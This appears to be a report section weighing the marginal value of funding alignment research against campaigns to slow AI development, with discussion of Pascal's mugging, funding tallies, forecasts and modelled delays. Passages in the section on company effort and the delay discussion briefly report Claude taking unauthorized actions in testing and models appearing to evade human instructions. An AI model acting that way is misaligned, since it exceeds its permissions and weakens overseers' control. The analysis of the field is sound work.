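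This reasoning is sound for a player who has no other way to win. If route A has no chance, all the effort in the search model should go to B, even if B has only a 5% chance. Ladish warned against assuming that some clever scheme will work, and thought that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them. He also thought it reasonable to work on one essential part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail. That applies when an outcome needs several things at once, although the work is worth less the less likely the other parts are to succeed.

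The main reply was that people dealing with AI, unlike card players, can't list all their outs, and one commenter stressed that they never will. A person who sees only one way to win may therefore sacrifice others without noticing. For example, suppose a campaigner believes that a halt, with a 5% chance, is humanity's only hope, but ways of surviving that the campaigner hasn't thought of add another 8%. A drastic tactic that raises the 5% to 6% would look like progress to the campaigner, but if it also halved the 8%, the total chance of survival would fall from 13% to 10%.

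Another commenter made the point in the game's terms, saying one of your outs may be that the next few turns go better than you expect, and in that case ordinary good play beats nearly every desperate gamble. Others worried that a hundred people each playing to a different out would get in one another's way, and that it's much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem.

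Ladish accepted the worry about dangerous plans but thought too few people were trying to come up with good ones. He expected that, if humanity wins, it will usually be because some people found outs and played to them. He may well be right, but this explains success only after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone decide how much to give up for an out that might not be real.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

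If the next unit of effort matters so little, it may not seem worth making. Critics sometimes call work on AI risk a "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a story in which a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but he hands over the wallet because the promised reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour gives the mugger a more modern pitch, based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

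A Pascal's mugging depends on the tiny chance that your action makes a difference, so the common defence that the danger from AI isn't improbable misses the point. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) shows this with an example. God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. There is a 50% chance of hell, but you would still be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

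The distinction between level and slope also applies to the risk. Thornley thinks AI safety passes the test anyway, since most readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. That seems too quick, because people who can reach someone powerful may still rarely change what that person does.

Yudkowsky uses a different test. In a comment on *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he argued that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the result, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He thought it becomes Pascal's wager if the whole route has a tiny chance of success and people use the huge stakes to shut down discussion of whether to put the next effort somewhere else. He said he wouldn't take on a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

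He was responding to a talk that multiplied four estimates: an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they do. The talk gave the product as 7%, which Yudkowsky compared to the odds people accept when they found an internet company. A critic in the thread replied that a donor would have to replace the 30% with the chance that humanity survives if the donor's chosen organisation gets funding and dies if it doesn't.

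Yudkowsky's and Thornley's tests can give different answers about the same gift. Yudkowsky's test looks at the route's chance of success, and both routes pass because neither route A's 60% nor route B's 5% is tiny. Thornley's test looks at the chance that the gift itself brings about a good outcome that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In the report's first table, that chance is about one in a million for a $10,000 donation to route B and one in ten million for the same donation to route A. By Thornley's test, the gift to route A looks more like a Pascal's mugging, even though route A is more likely to succeed.

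Thornley's post drew two replies that partly reconcile the tests. One commenter said that people who point to the high risk are usually arguing about what society or the US government should do, and a government plausibly can reduce the risk a lot. Thornley agreed that the defence works in that setting. Another commenter changed the story so that a vast number of people can each hand over a wallet, and all the wallets together are sure to save everyone. If each person refuses because one wallet is so unlikely to matter, everyone goes to hell. So the size of one person's effect can't settle the question when many small contributions add up to a large one. If the whole route is hopeless, the contributions don't add up and the worry still applies.

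### Should very small probabilities count?

Much of the philosophical dispute doesn't affect the choice between A and B. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen describes a principle called stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. If only a good outcome and a bad one are possible, the option with the higher chance of the good outcome is better, however small the difference. A donor who has decided to give to AI risk work should therefore prefer one chance in a million of the good outcome to one in ten million. The dispute does matter for someone choosing between AI risk work and, for example, a charity that is certain to save a life.

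Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certainty of something good. In one argument for it, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a person has a year to live. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say which trade was a mistake, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

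Kosonen also sets out problems for fanatics. One involves a game whose prizes have no upper limit and whose expected value is infinite. A fanatic would rather hold a ticket for this game than any finite prize. So after playing and winning something, however large, the fanatic would pay $100 to swap the winnings for a ticket to a slightly worse version of the game. Knowing this in advance, the fanatic would pay $50 to block the swap, although declining it would cost nothing. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, partly because lessons from infinite cases may not apply to finite ones.

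The obvious alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This avoids Pascal's mugging but needs a cut-off, and people can get around a cut-off by dividing a risk into smaller pieces. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of crossing a road without looking, which it roughly estimates adds an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 could cross without looking every time, but after 60 years of daily crossings, their chance of injury would be about 16%.

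The result also depends on what people discount. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, "naive" discounting ignores unlikely outcomes, while "state" discounting ignores unlikely states of the world. If the overall chance of a good outcome is 62%, naive discounting doesn't ignore that outcome, so a small gift to B keeps its full value. State discounting could ignore the one-in-a-million case in which the gift decides everything, which would make the gift worthless. Naive discounting can also make it worthless if someone divides "a good outcome" into millions of slightly different futures, each too unlikely to count. A third version, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes and ignores only the very best and very worst, so it matters less how people divide them.

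Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that these difficulties are not a reason to accept fanaticism, because some affect only the less plausible ways of resisting it and fanatics face the others too.

Ordinary practice gives some guidance on where to draw the line. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts a cautious lower limit at one in a million, because people routinely act on risks larger than that and think it sensible. People prepare for even smaller risks. Pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never see, though the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is below one in a million per flight, and astronomers watch for asteroids that are even less likely to strike. But these precautions mostly take little effort or money. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies *any* sacrifice at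 one-in-a-million odds. That distinction matters for a career in AI safety, which takes decades rather than the two seconds needed to fasten a seatbelt.

Another approach is to ask why the route is unlikely to work. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares a man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both offers cost pocket change and will almost certainly achieve nothing. Kaczmarek thinks a rational person may ignore the first offer, because magic could work only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong, but can't ignore the second merely because snow is unlikely. An international halt looks more like the second case, because countries have signed arms-control treaties before and a halt would require unusual politics but nothing that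 contradicts the known laws of nature.

A commenter under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* judged small probabilities by the evidence behind them rather than by their size. A one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical data would be worth acting on if the stakes were high enough, while a much larger made-up one might not be. Another commenter said weak evidence was the real source of the worry about AI safety work. An estimate of one person's effect might multiply five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. The post's author preferred to lower such estimates to allow for weak evidence and then take the adjusted figures at face value.

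This adjustment, unlike the dispute about fanaticism, can change the choice between routes. The less people know about a route, the more they should lower their estimate of what a dollar would add to it, and neglected routes usually have the shortest track records. If a sceptic halves the estimate for A and divides the estimate for B by 20, B loses its tenfold advantage in the first table.

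## Evidence on funding, staffing and the effect of extra effort

There are few real figures to replace the invented ones for routes A and B. The available evidence is weak overall. It consists of spending totals, headcounts, a few forecasts by people who know the field, and models of how long particular measures would delay dangerous AI. The spending totals are the most reliable part, but they show only how crowded the field is. Estimates of what more effort would achieve are mostly personal judgement.

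### What donors give

A public tally from mid-2026 has these figures for the largest funders of AI safety work:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
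| SFF, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

Six smaller funders bring the totals to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026.

Many of these numbers are guesses. The Longview forecast doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is an estimate based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to spend $1 billion across all causes. Some money appears twice because funders give to or through one another, though the compiler doubts that this changes the overall picture much. Coefficient's 2025 figure leaves out any grants that Coefficient has not published.

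The estimate of $1 billion for Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2026 looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes. If a third of that $1 billion went to other causes, Coefficient's AI safety giving would rise about 1.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

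The tally doesn't separate alignment from prevention. Coefficient gave a little over $140 million to technical safety research in 2025, about a third of its AI safety total, so not all of the $400 million is alignment money. Much of the rest seems to have gone to policy research, training and journalism, and few of those grants paid for campaigns to slow AI down. Tallinn is an exception among the big donors, since his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

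### Researchers and advocates

In 2025 the head of a small American advocacy group counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He spent a few hours sorting people by the job titles on their employers' websites and LinkedIn, and was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

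The count leaves out technical alignment researchers, government staff and his own group's ten employees. It also leaves out British research groups, although much of their work is relevant to American policy. Some researchers do a little advocacy. If each spent 10% of their time on it and was half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio of researchers to advocates would fall to about 2.8. He kept the list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified them. He also had a stake in the result, because most of the big AI safety donors had declined to fund his group. Still, advocates would outnumber researchers only if he had misclassified a great many people.

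He argued that research affects policy mainly by making advocates more effective, so a small team of advocates can't make use of a large team of researchers. On this view, a large effort needs some researchers, but a very small one should put everyone into advocacy.

How much this favours advocacy depends on an assumption about how the two kinds of work combine. Suppose influence on policy is proportional to

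R^k × A^(1−k)

where R is the number of researchers, A is the number of advocates and k is the weight on research. If the weights are equal, one more advocate adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. If k is 0.78, they add the same amount, and above that another researcher is worth more. The headcount can't tell anyone what k is.

The 56 or so advocates include people who want modest rules as well as people who want a halt, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the prevention route. The number campaigning full-time for a halt in the United States was presumably smaller.

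### Lobbying money and a tax argument

A May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar case based on spending. It reported that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the American federal government in 2025, more than 300 times the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety group allowed to lobby without limit.

The gap is surely large, but the comparison overstates it by setting a whole industry against one organisation. The industry total is also less certain than it looks. The post cites almost $92 million in AI-related fees to lobbying firms over nine months, and $36 million in lobbying by eight large technology companies over six months. These figures can overlap, because a company's reported spending includes what it pays outside firms. Federal lobbying reports give one total per client each quarter and list the issues without dividing the money between them,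 so any figure for AI depends on how much of each total the analyst attributes to AI.

It is less clear how a large spending gap affects the value of the next dollar. Opponents' money isn't effort on the prevention route, so it doesn't enter the neglectedness formula, but it can change the success curve. In a simple model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Against $100 million, a side with $310,000 has a 0.3% chance, and another $1 million raises that by about 1 percentage point. If the same side already had $20 million, another $1 million would still add 0.7 points. On a logarithmic curve, by contrast, the next dollar would be worth about one sixty-fifth as much at $20 million as at $310,000. Real legislatures don't award votes in proportion to spending, but the example shows that being heavily outspent can make returns diminish much more slowly.

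The post advises donors to give less money and send it to groups that lobby. American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to groups that may lobby freely. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same amount. To do as much good overall, each dollar given to the lobbying group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity, which is a modest requirement if the group is as short of money as the post says.

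The calculation doesn't apply to gifts of shares, which have further tax advantages. That is a serious limitation, because many of the new donors work at AI companies and hold their wealth in shares.

Commenters corrected other parts of the argument. The post had searched Coefficient's list of 158 grants for 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three policy grants. One commenter quickly named five more recipients of over $1 million, and the author admitted that the search had not been a robust method. Another pointed out that several ordinary charities, including MIRI and PauseAI, do advocacy and that most of them are also short of money. Donors can therefore support advocacy and keep the tax deduction.

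### Effort inside AI companies

Donations are only part of the effort on the alignment route, and perhaps the smaller part. After Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took unauthorized actions during development and testing, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned researchers who normally train new models to safeguard and security work. The engineers alone number nearly three times the full count of American governance advocates. At a guessed cost of $500,000 per engineer, the move is worth $75 million a year, more than any donor except Coefficient gave in 2025.

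Not all of that counts as alignment work, since preventing outages doesn't make a model pursue the right goals.

Computing power could matter even more than staff. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use their chips, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers for an imaginary company, 64% of computing power goes to making AI more capable, 4% to other research, including safety, and 4% to systems that check for misuse. If a real company spent $10 billion a year on computing and used 4% of it for safety research, that share would be worth $400 million, as much as Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025.

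Until companies publish figures like these, any estimate of how neglected the alignment route is could be off by more than a factor of two, and perhaps by more than a factor of five.

### When funding rises 2.5-fold

On a logarithmic curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total effort x. If x is measured by Coefficient's giving and rises from $400 million to $1 billion, the next dollar is worth 40% of what it was before. If x is measured by the whole field's donations and rises from $550 million to $1.8 billion, the next dollar is worth 31% of what it was before.

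On the curve that Coefficient once used for GiveWell, where returns diminish more slowly, a 2.5-fold rise in funding leaves the next dollar worth 71% of its former value.

Both calculations treat x as one year's spending. For research, where old results stay useful, x should probably be everything spent so far. Suppose donors had spent $2 billion by the end of 2025 and added $1 billion in 2026. On the logarithmic curve, a dollar added at the end of 2026 is worth two-thirds as much as one added a year earlier. For campaigns, one year's spending may be closer to the right measure, because politicians and voters forget earlier campaigns.

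Some evidence suggests that returns have diminished more slowly than a logarithmic curve would predict. Coefficient's technical safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team that makes them tripled in size. An employee wrote that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic in annual spending, the last dollars spent in 2025 would have been worth only about 29% as much as the last dollars spent in 2024.

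A likely explanation is that in 2024 the team had more good proposals than it had time to evaluate. The same employee estimated that only about 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and a former Coefficient grantmaker recalled promising proposals waiting in a queue or being rejected for lack of staff. If that is right, another evaluator may be worth more than another few million dollars. An obvious weakness of this evidence is that Coefficient was rating its own grants, most of them long before anyone could know whether they had worked.

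Coefficient has also estimated that the giving opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal spending on AI safety, because it isn't well placed to fund them itself. This is one of the few published comparisons of the marginal effects of two sources of funding. It comes from an organisation that would like outside donors to give more, but its explanation is plausible, since large foundations face legal and reputational limits on political work.

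If funding for both routes grows at the same rate, the route where an extra dollar does more good stays the same. Suppose alignment has $400 million and prevention has $100 million, and each gains the same number of points per doubling. The next dollar is worth four times as much in prevention as in alignment, and this ratio stays the same if both budgets grow 2.5-fold. But if donors find this argument convincing and give prevention another $400 million while alignment's funding stays the same, the next dollar is worth 25% more in alignment.

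That could happen within a year. Longview's giving will grow almost sixfold between 2025 and 2026 if the forecast is right. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group, which is about 65 times the lobbying budget of the largest safety lobby. The commenter who described advocacy groups as short of money was unsure whether that would still be true a year later.

Much more money may be coming. TNW reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would exceed what all the donors in the mid-2026 tally expect to give to the field this year. But the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the money would shrink if AI shares fell.

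New funding also might not reach every route. Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum expect donors who made their money at Anthropic to prefer technical research. If so, advocacy could become relatively more neglected even as the field's total funding grows. Someone choosing a career in 2026 therefore needs a forecast of each route's funding in 2030 more than a record of its funding in 2025.

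### Two forecasters' estimates

In 2022 two forecasters tried to estimate directly how much effort matters, using a scenario from Karnofsky. In the scenario, a fairly cautious company expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. The company has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

Each first estimated the chance that the company would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One added up several ways of solving alignment: 10% for an unforeseen insight and 5% for each of three known lines of research, for a total of 25%. The other started with the chance that AI would be aligned by default and added the chance of fixing it if it wasn't, for a total of 56%. The chance of fixing it depended heavily on whether AI assistants could help.

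They then asked how much of this chance would disappear if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, vanished. They wanted to know the effect of doubling the effort, but found it easier to imagine losing existing work than to imagine what new people would do.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 25% | 56% |
| Share of that chance lost with half the effort | 3% | 0.4% |
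| Range for that share | 0.5–10% | 0.1–2% |
| Loss in percentage points | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Implied elasticity | 0.04 | 0.006 |

Two forecasters worked through the same scenario together, and the one who was more pessimistic about the outcome thought extra effort mattered more. A lower estimate of the overall chance of success can therefore go with a higher estimate of the marginal effect of effort.

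Both thought extra effort would have a small effect. The first believed success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls, but also thought extra researchers could help a lot in the last months before transformative AI. The second doubted AI risk was very fixable, and thought the number of people working on it was either far too low or far too high.

These figures are much less encouraging than Hazem's assumption that each doubling of effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. If doubling effort adds as many points as halving it takes away, the first forecaster's estimate implies that a doubling removes 1% of the remaining risk, and the second's implies 0.5%. In a field of 1,100 people with logarithmic returns, a newcomer of average talent would have about one chance in 100,000 of making the difference by the first estimate, and one in 340,000 by the second.

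Relying on numbers like these would be unwise. Neither forecaster derived the 3% or the 0.4% from a model, and the first called the estimate very rough. The ranges show how far each forecaster expected their estimate to move after a few months of full-time thinking about the question, and they span a factor of 100. The question also treats everyone working on AI risk as one group, so the answers don't show whether an alignment researcher or a treaty campaigner adds more. The answers apply only if a cautious company is in the lead, and they predate most of the field's growth.

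The low elasticities still deserve some weight. If they are even roughly right for a large, well-funded route, the 0.05 assumed for route A in the worked comparison wasn't unfairly low.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Newer estimates often measure a delay in AI development instead of a change in the chance of survival. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had caused it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

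The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, thought it was worth much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the group's model gave a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks. He considered this estimate slightly too low.

The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. In models of this kind, progress is growth in effective computing power, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. While pretraining is delayed, researchers can still run experiments and improve the software, and they can apply what they learned when the run starts. The company mostly loses six weeks' use of the new model, including its help with further research.

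A lasting restriction has a much larger effect. In the simpler model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), software improves only through experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the rate at which the length of tasks AI can complete grows. If that length had been doubling every four months, it would double every eight, and the delay would keep getting longer. The result depends on the assumption that AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone.

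Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They slightly prefer the cap, which works at once, but think the best policy would combine it with a waiting period, which has longer-term benefits.

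Months of delay are hard to compare with percentage points of probability. We can convert roughly between them using the invented curve from the discussion of a temporary halt, again assuming superintelligence is five years away if nothing delays it.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Gain on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 0.02–0.04 points |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | 0.3 points |
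| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 1.3–1.8 points |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | 4.2 points |

The comparison is loose because the estimates measure delays to different events. Those for the two waiting periods measure the delay until AI can do nearly all office work, while Larsen and Dean's estimate for the cap measures the delay until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Lifland also warns that the estimates for waiting periods have wide distributions, and the modelling for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If superintelligence were one year away, each day of delay would be worth nearly twice as much on this curve.

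The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out any effect of the delay on safety. Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment work. On the same curve, making alignment research permanently 1% faster adds 0.22 points, about seven times as much as a delay of two and a half days, so a tiny improvement in alignment work could matter more than the delay itself. It is unknown whether six weeks of extra attention at one company produces even that much.

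Effects on other companies are missing too. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread through competition for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice only because it helps them get the job. The indirect effect of a delay at one company could be several times the direct one if it made two others adopt a 14-day wait, but the benefit could disappear if the delay only let them catch up.

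The same doubt applies to other countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese developers too, but by less.

The cause of the delay is also unclear. Critics had been asking AI companies to slow down for years, and pressure grew in 2026 after models appeared to evade human instructions. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share prospectus on 26 October, and had said the reason was to protect the model from theft. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Campaigners may have contributed a great deal or nothing, and a donor can't work out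 from this case how much difference another dollar for campaigning would have made.

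## The dispute between alignment research and slowing AI development

Nobody has measured what an extra dollar achieves in alignment research or in slowing AI development, but donors and researchers have to choose between them, and several have published their reasons. Most mix claims about which approach will work with claims about where more effort would help. This is sometimes reasonable, because one approach's chance of success can affect the value of work on the other.

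### Dickens's case for advocacy

In September 2025 Dickens, who later built the animal-welfare model described above, published a review of the AI safety field for Rethink Priorities, a research group. He thinks that technical research and policy "both seem unlikely to work" as ways of preventing extinction. He recommends policy advocacy anyway, because it is more neglected than research and because, for several reasons, he is more hopeful about it.

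| Dickens's reason | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Technical research gets much more money than policy | Marginal effect |
| Alignment is nowhere near solved, while it's less clear what good regulation would take | Overall chance |
| The public likes AI regulation, though Congress and the Trump administration don't | Overall chance |
| Congress may be friendlier after the 2026 elections | Overall chance |
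| SB 1047, a California safety bill, nearly became law | Marginal effect, if the next attempt needs only a little more support |

His 2024 and 2025 posts about his own donations make much the same recommendation but stress different reasons. In the summary of *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he wrote that alignment research may well fail to solve the problem in time, so policy work seems more promising. That compares overall chances of success and leaves out what a donation would change. In the short version in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that policy and advocacy are much more neglected, which is a more useful reason for a donor.

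Dickens says he did not seriously try to measure how neglected advocacy is. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, cites quick estimates that work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites the headcount of American governance staff from the previous section, but that count compares advocates with policy researchers, so it can't show that advocacy is more neglected than alignment research. He is probably right that it is, since AI companies pay for a lot of safety research, while most of their policy spending opposes regulation.

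If alignment research receives ten times as much money as advocacy and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does more good in advocacy as long as doubling advocacy spending would raise the chance of success by more than a tenth as much as doubling research spending. Dickens could therefore believe that policy is several times harder to make progress on than alignment and still be right to prefer funding advocacy.

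He doesn't treat neglectedness as decisive elsewhere. He considers the welfare of digital minds and several other problems more neglected than misalignment, but sets them aside because, if transformative AI arrives soon, there is "virtually no chance" of solving them first. He also thinks a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome, yet leaves direct lobbying for an international treaty off his list of top projects because he doesn't know how to do it. This is reasonable, but it means his case for advocacy depends on advocates having good plans as well as on how few advocates there are.

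### A near-win in California

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It passed the California legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Dickens takes this as a sign that a win "isn't far away in possibility-space".

If he is right, extra effort would have a much larger effect. Suppose the effort needed to pass such a law could be up to 1,000 times the effort so far, with each doubling equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Doubling the campaign then has a 10% chance of success. If the near-win means that four times the effort would certainly be enough, doubling the campaign has a 50% chance.

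But a bill has to pass every stage, and getting through most of them doesn't show that it came close to passing the last. The legislature's votes are good evidence about legislators but much weaker evidence about a governor, who may have objections that no amount of similar campaigning would overcome. Opponents can also spend more next time, once they know the threat is real.

Later events give Dickens some support. In September 2025, a year after SB 1047's defeat, the governor signed SB 53, a narrower bill that requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Dickens's review says this kind of rule should be easy to advocate for but isn't strong enough to prevent extinction. Neither bill resembles a halt, so getting from such bills to a halt depends on weak rules making strong ones more likely. Dickens looked briefly at historical examples, and his impression was that weak rules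 do this more often than not.

His forecast about Congress is still untested in December 2026, because the members elected in November don't take their seats until January. The outgoing Congress offered little encouragement. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI in September 2025, and campaigners were still asking for a floor vote in 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported in September that the United States and China had said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. A plan to resume talks is more than a strict pessimist would have predicted, but it is still far from an agreement.

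Dickens also cites *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), which found that most factors didn't predict whether a lobbying campaign would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. If that holds for AI, the value of an extra dollar spent on advocacy depends heavily on who is hired with it, and an average value for all advocacy would hide most of the variation.

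### MIRI's move from research to policy

In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained why it was putting policy and communications ahead of research. It said policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This ranks plans by their overall chance of success rather than by how much extra effort would improve that chance, so it isn't enough on its own to decide where MIRI's staff should work.

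The update also contains evidence about what extra effort achieves. In 2023 a small amount of public outreach had a much larger effect than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders judged that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". An organisation that gets surprisingly good results from its first efforts in one area and poor results from years of work in another has a reason to shift its effort to the first, even if it thinks both will probably fail.

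Page views and questions from senators measure attention, and nobody knows how much attention raises the chance of a treaty. The failed research push is better evidence against MIRI's own approach than against alignment research in general. Still, this evidence is the strongest part of the case, and the short version in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) omits it, saying only that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement.

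Pessimism about alignment can also be a valid reason to work on a halt. In the earlier example of a temporary halt, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.27 points. If the chance of a good outcome without a halt were only 2%, instead of 33%, the same extra point would add 0.58. A commenter defending MIRI's position reasoned similarly, saying he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. The argument requires a halt to make a good outcome much more likely, so it doesn't work for someone who thinks alignment would still be hopeless after decades of delay, unless the halt could be permanent.

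In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought its comparative advantage was in research, including technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Her objection is mostly about what MIRI in particular could add, so it doesn't require alignment to be likelier to succeed than policy.

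Another commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped the idea. The commenter wanted more support "on the margin" for people with their own approaches to alignment. So neglectedness can also favour alignment research, if a donor considers a small and unusual part of the field rather than the whole.

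### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in a debate about pausing AI that it isn't reasonable to call technical progress on alignment hopeless, because people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. He said that a few years before flight or nuclear energy was achieved, eminent scientists would have ranked many other problems as easier. He suspected that the same tendency had led charities to favor mosquito nets over malaria vaccines and gene drives.

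This argument concerns alignment's overall chance of success. It works well against anybody who puts that chance near zero, but it is a weaker reason to expect success, because people remember the breakthroughs that experts failed to foresee better than the ones experts promised and never delivered. One reply pointed out that science may also surprise us by making AI more capable. Fast progress is a reason for dread if capabilities research finishes before alignment research. Ngo answered that nobody knows which problem is easier. Another participant thought the uncertainty wasn't symmetrical, because solving alignment early does no harm, while building dangerous AI too early might be fatal.

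Ngo also thought alignment research was much harder to speed up than renewable energy, because progress is harder to measure, the target moves faster and funding is less of a bottleneck. He was explaining why the field shouldn't sacrifice its culture of curiosity for more successful activism, but the point also matters to donors. If he's right, alignment might have much better odds than pessimists think and still gain little from another million dollars. His view would then be a stronger argument for recruiting a few excellent researchers than for giving money.

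He worried that pause campaigns might damage alignment research by opposing the most productive work because it seemed to distract from the real problem, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. He didn't ask campaigners to stop, and said he too would like AI development to go more slowly. One reply described the opposite scenario, in which researchers make progress too slowly or draw talent into work that speeds AI up, while campaigners build a broad coalition and win national laws. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither he nor the reply gave evidence about how often such things happen.

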